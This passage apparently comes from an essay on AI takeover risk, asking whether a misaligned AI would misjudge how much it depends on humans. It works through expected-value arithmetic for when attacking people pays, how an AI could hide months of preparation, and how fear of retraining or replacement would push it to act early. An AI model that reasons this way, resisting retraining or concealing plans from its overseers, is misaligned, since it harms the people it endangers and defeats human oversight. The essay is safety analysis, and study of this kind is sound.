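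Even for states, these conditions don't make war predictable. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that they are necessary but not sufficient, so that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. An AI's decision could be just as hard to predict if it valued attacking and holding back about equally, especially if its estimates varied from run to run as much as Gemini's did in Yamakawa's study.

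### Would a capable AI know better?

A natural objection is that an AI able to kill billions of people would be clever enough to understand what it runs on. Higasi, commenting on LessWrong, expects an intelligent enough AI to realize that it needs people to maintain its infrastructure, perhaps for decades. Similarly, Goldstein defines the AI systems he is writing about as able to reason strategically, which includes knowing what they are capable of.

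The objection is convincing for the basic fact of dependence. Current models can already name most of what a data center needs, and a far more capable AI would be very unlikely to overlook electricity. The objection is less convincing for sizes and delays, because AI abilities are uneven. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites an international safety report that calls these abilities "jagged." Leading systems do very well in some difficult fields but still fail at some simpler tasks, including certain kinds of counting, spatial reasoning and recovery from errors during long tasks.

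An AI might also have the skill it needs and not use it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes how the coding agent Claude Code repeatedly failed to produce chess endgame positions. It had already loaded chess software that could have checked whether its positions were valid, but it kept using the approach that wasn't working. The paper attributes this to a lack of metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking.

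Greater intelligence may not give an AI special insight into itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in various tests. Even when a model saw the exact questions, the correlation between its predictions and its behavior was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. When a model instead used a record of its past behavior, the correlation was 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when predicting that model's behavior from the same record. If the same is true of dependencies, an AI would have to learn about its own from outside records, which it might interpret no better than anyone else.

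The knowledge needed to cause great harm also differs from the knowledge needed to survive it. An AI could become very good at designing pathogens because laboratory work shows fairly quickly whether a design is right. It would get no such feedback on whether the world's chip factories could operate without their staff.

The weight of this argument depends on how long the unevenness lasts. AI systems have overcome many of their well-known weaknesses within a year or two, so a weakness from early 2026 is poor evidence about the systems of 2030. But the objection holds only if every dangerous AI understands what it depends on, and there may be many such systems. If each of 100 AI systems independently had a 1% chance of a serious miscalculation, the chance that at least one made one would be about 63%. Copies of a single model would probably share the same beliefs, so the risk from 100 copies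 would be closer to the 1% risk from one system.

### Studying the question first

A careful AI could study its dependencies for months before doing anything irreversible. Much of this work would be easy to hide, because companies and researchers study supply chains all the time.

Reading and simulation would reveal many missed dependencies, but they would be less useful for work that depends on tacit knowledge. The AI would have to practice that work, which would take time, and AI Impacts thinks people would probably notice. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that if a new Claude model tried to take over the world that summer, it would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and people could watch for signs of this.

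Waiting is also risky for the AI. *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that further training might change its goals, which would be catastrophic from its point of view. Its developer might also abandon it because a better model came out or the board fired the chief executive. The AI would have to weigh the danger of acting before it had enough resources against the danger of never getting the chance to act.

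In the worked example, the AI that thinks ten and twenty supports are equally likely values an immediate attack at about 24. If it first found out which number was right, it would either attack, which is worth 30, or hold back, which is worth 20. The average is 25, about one point more than attacking immediately. If studying created more than about a 4% chance of the plan being discovered and stopped, the AI would do better to attack at once.

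A more uncertain AI would gain more from studying its dependencies, but an AI that was sure it needed only ten supports would see no reason to study them. The possibility that an AI would study before acting is therefore least reassuring for an overconfident AI, which is the most likely to miscalculate.

### Teaching AI systems what they depend on

If an AI might attack people because it doesn't know how much it depends on them, developers might try to teach their models about that dependence. *Capability self knowledge is an alignment property*, an essay by an independent researcher, argues that keeping AI systems ignorant of themselves doesn't make them safe, because a model that doesn't know its limits can't reliably stay within them. The essay is about abilities, but the same reasoning applies to dependencies.

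In the worked example, teaching works well at first. An AI that learns about the ten supports it missed lowers its estimate of what attacking is worth from 30 to 18, and doesn't attack. But it now also has a list of what to replace. If it can raise three of the twenty supports from a 95% chance of lasting to 99%, attacking is worth slightly more than 20 again.

Correcting an AI's estimate could also remove a fear that prevents harm. The AI that thought it might need ten, twenty or forty supports held back because of the two higher numbers. If its developer showed it that the right number was ten, it would attack.

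Whether knowledge of its dependencies deters an AI or helps it probably depends on how quickly and quietly the AI could act on that knowledge. An AI can't quickly and secretly train replacements for Taiwan's chip engineers, so knowing that it needs them should mostly restrain it. Knowing where a site keeps its spare fuses, or which one supplier it has to win over, would be far more useful to it. A cautious developer might therefore teach a model about the size of the industrial economy it depends on and keep site-specific weaknesses out of its training data.

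A developer that exaggerates an AI's dependence on people to make it more cautious risks losing the AI's trust. The AI could check some of the claims, and if it caught one lie, it would have reason to doubt everything else it had learned about needing people. Even teaching the AI accurately about its dependence may have a drawback, because it encourages the AI to think about its own survival, which developers may not want.

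Cotra would like someone to map the AI supply chain, which raises the same problem. The map would show governments how close AI is to managing without people, but it would probably also end up in the training text of later models. A map made today would give those models good reason to think they need tens of millions of people. If the number fell to a few thousand, an accurate map would give them much less reason to avoid harming people.
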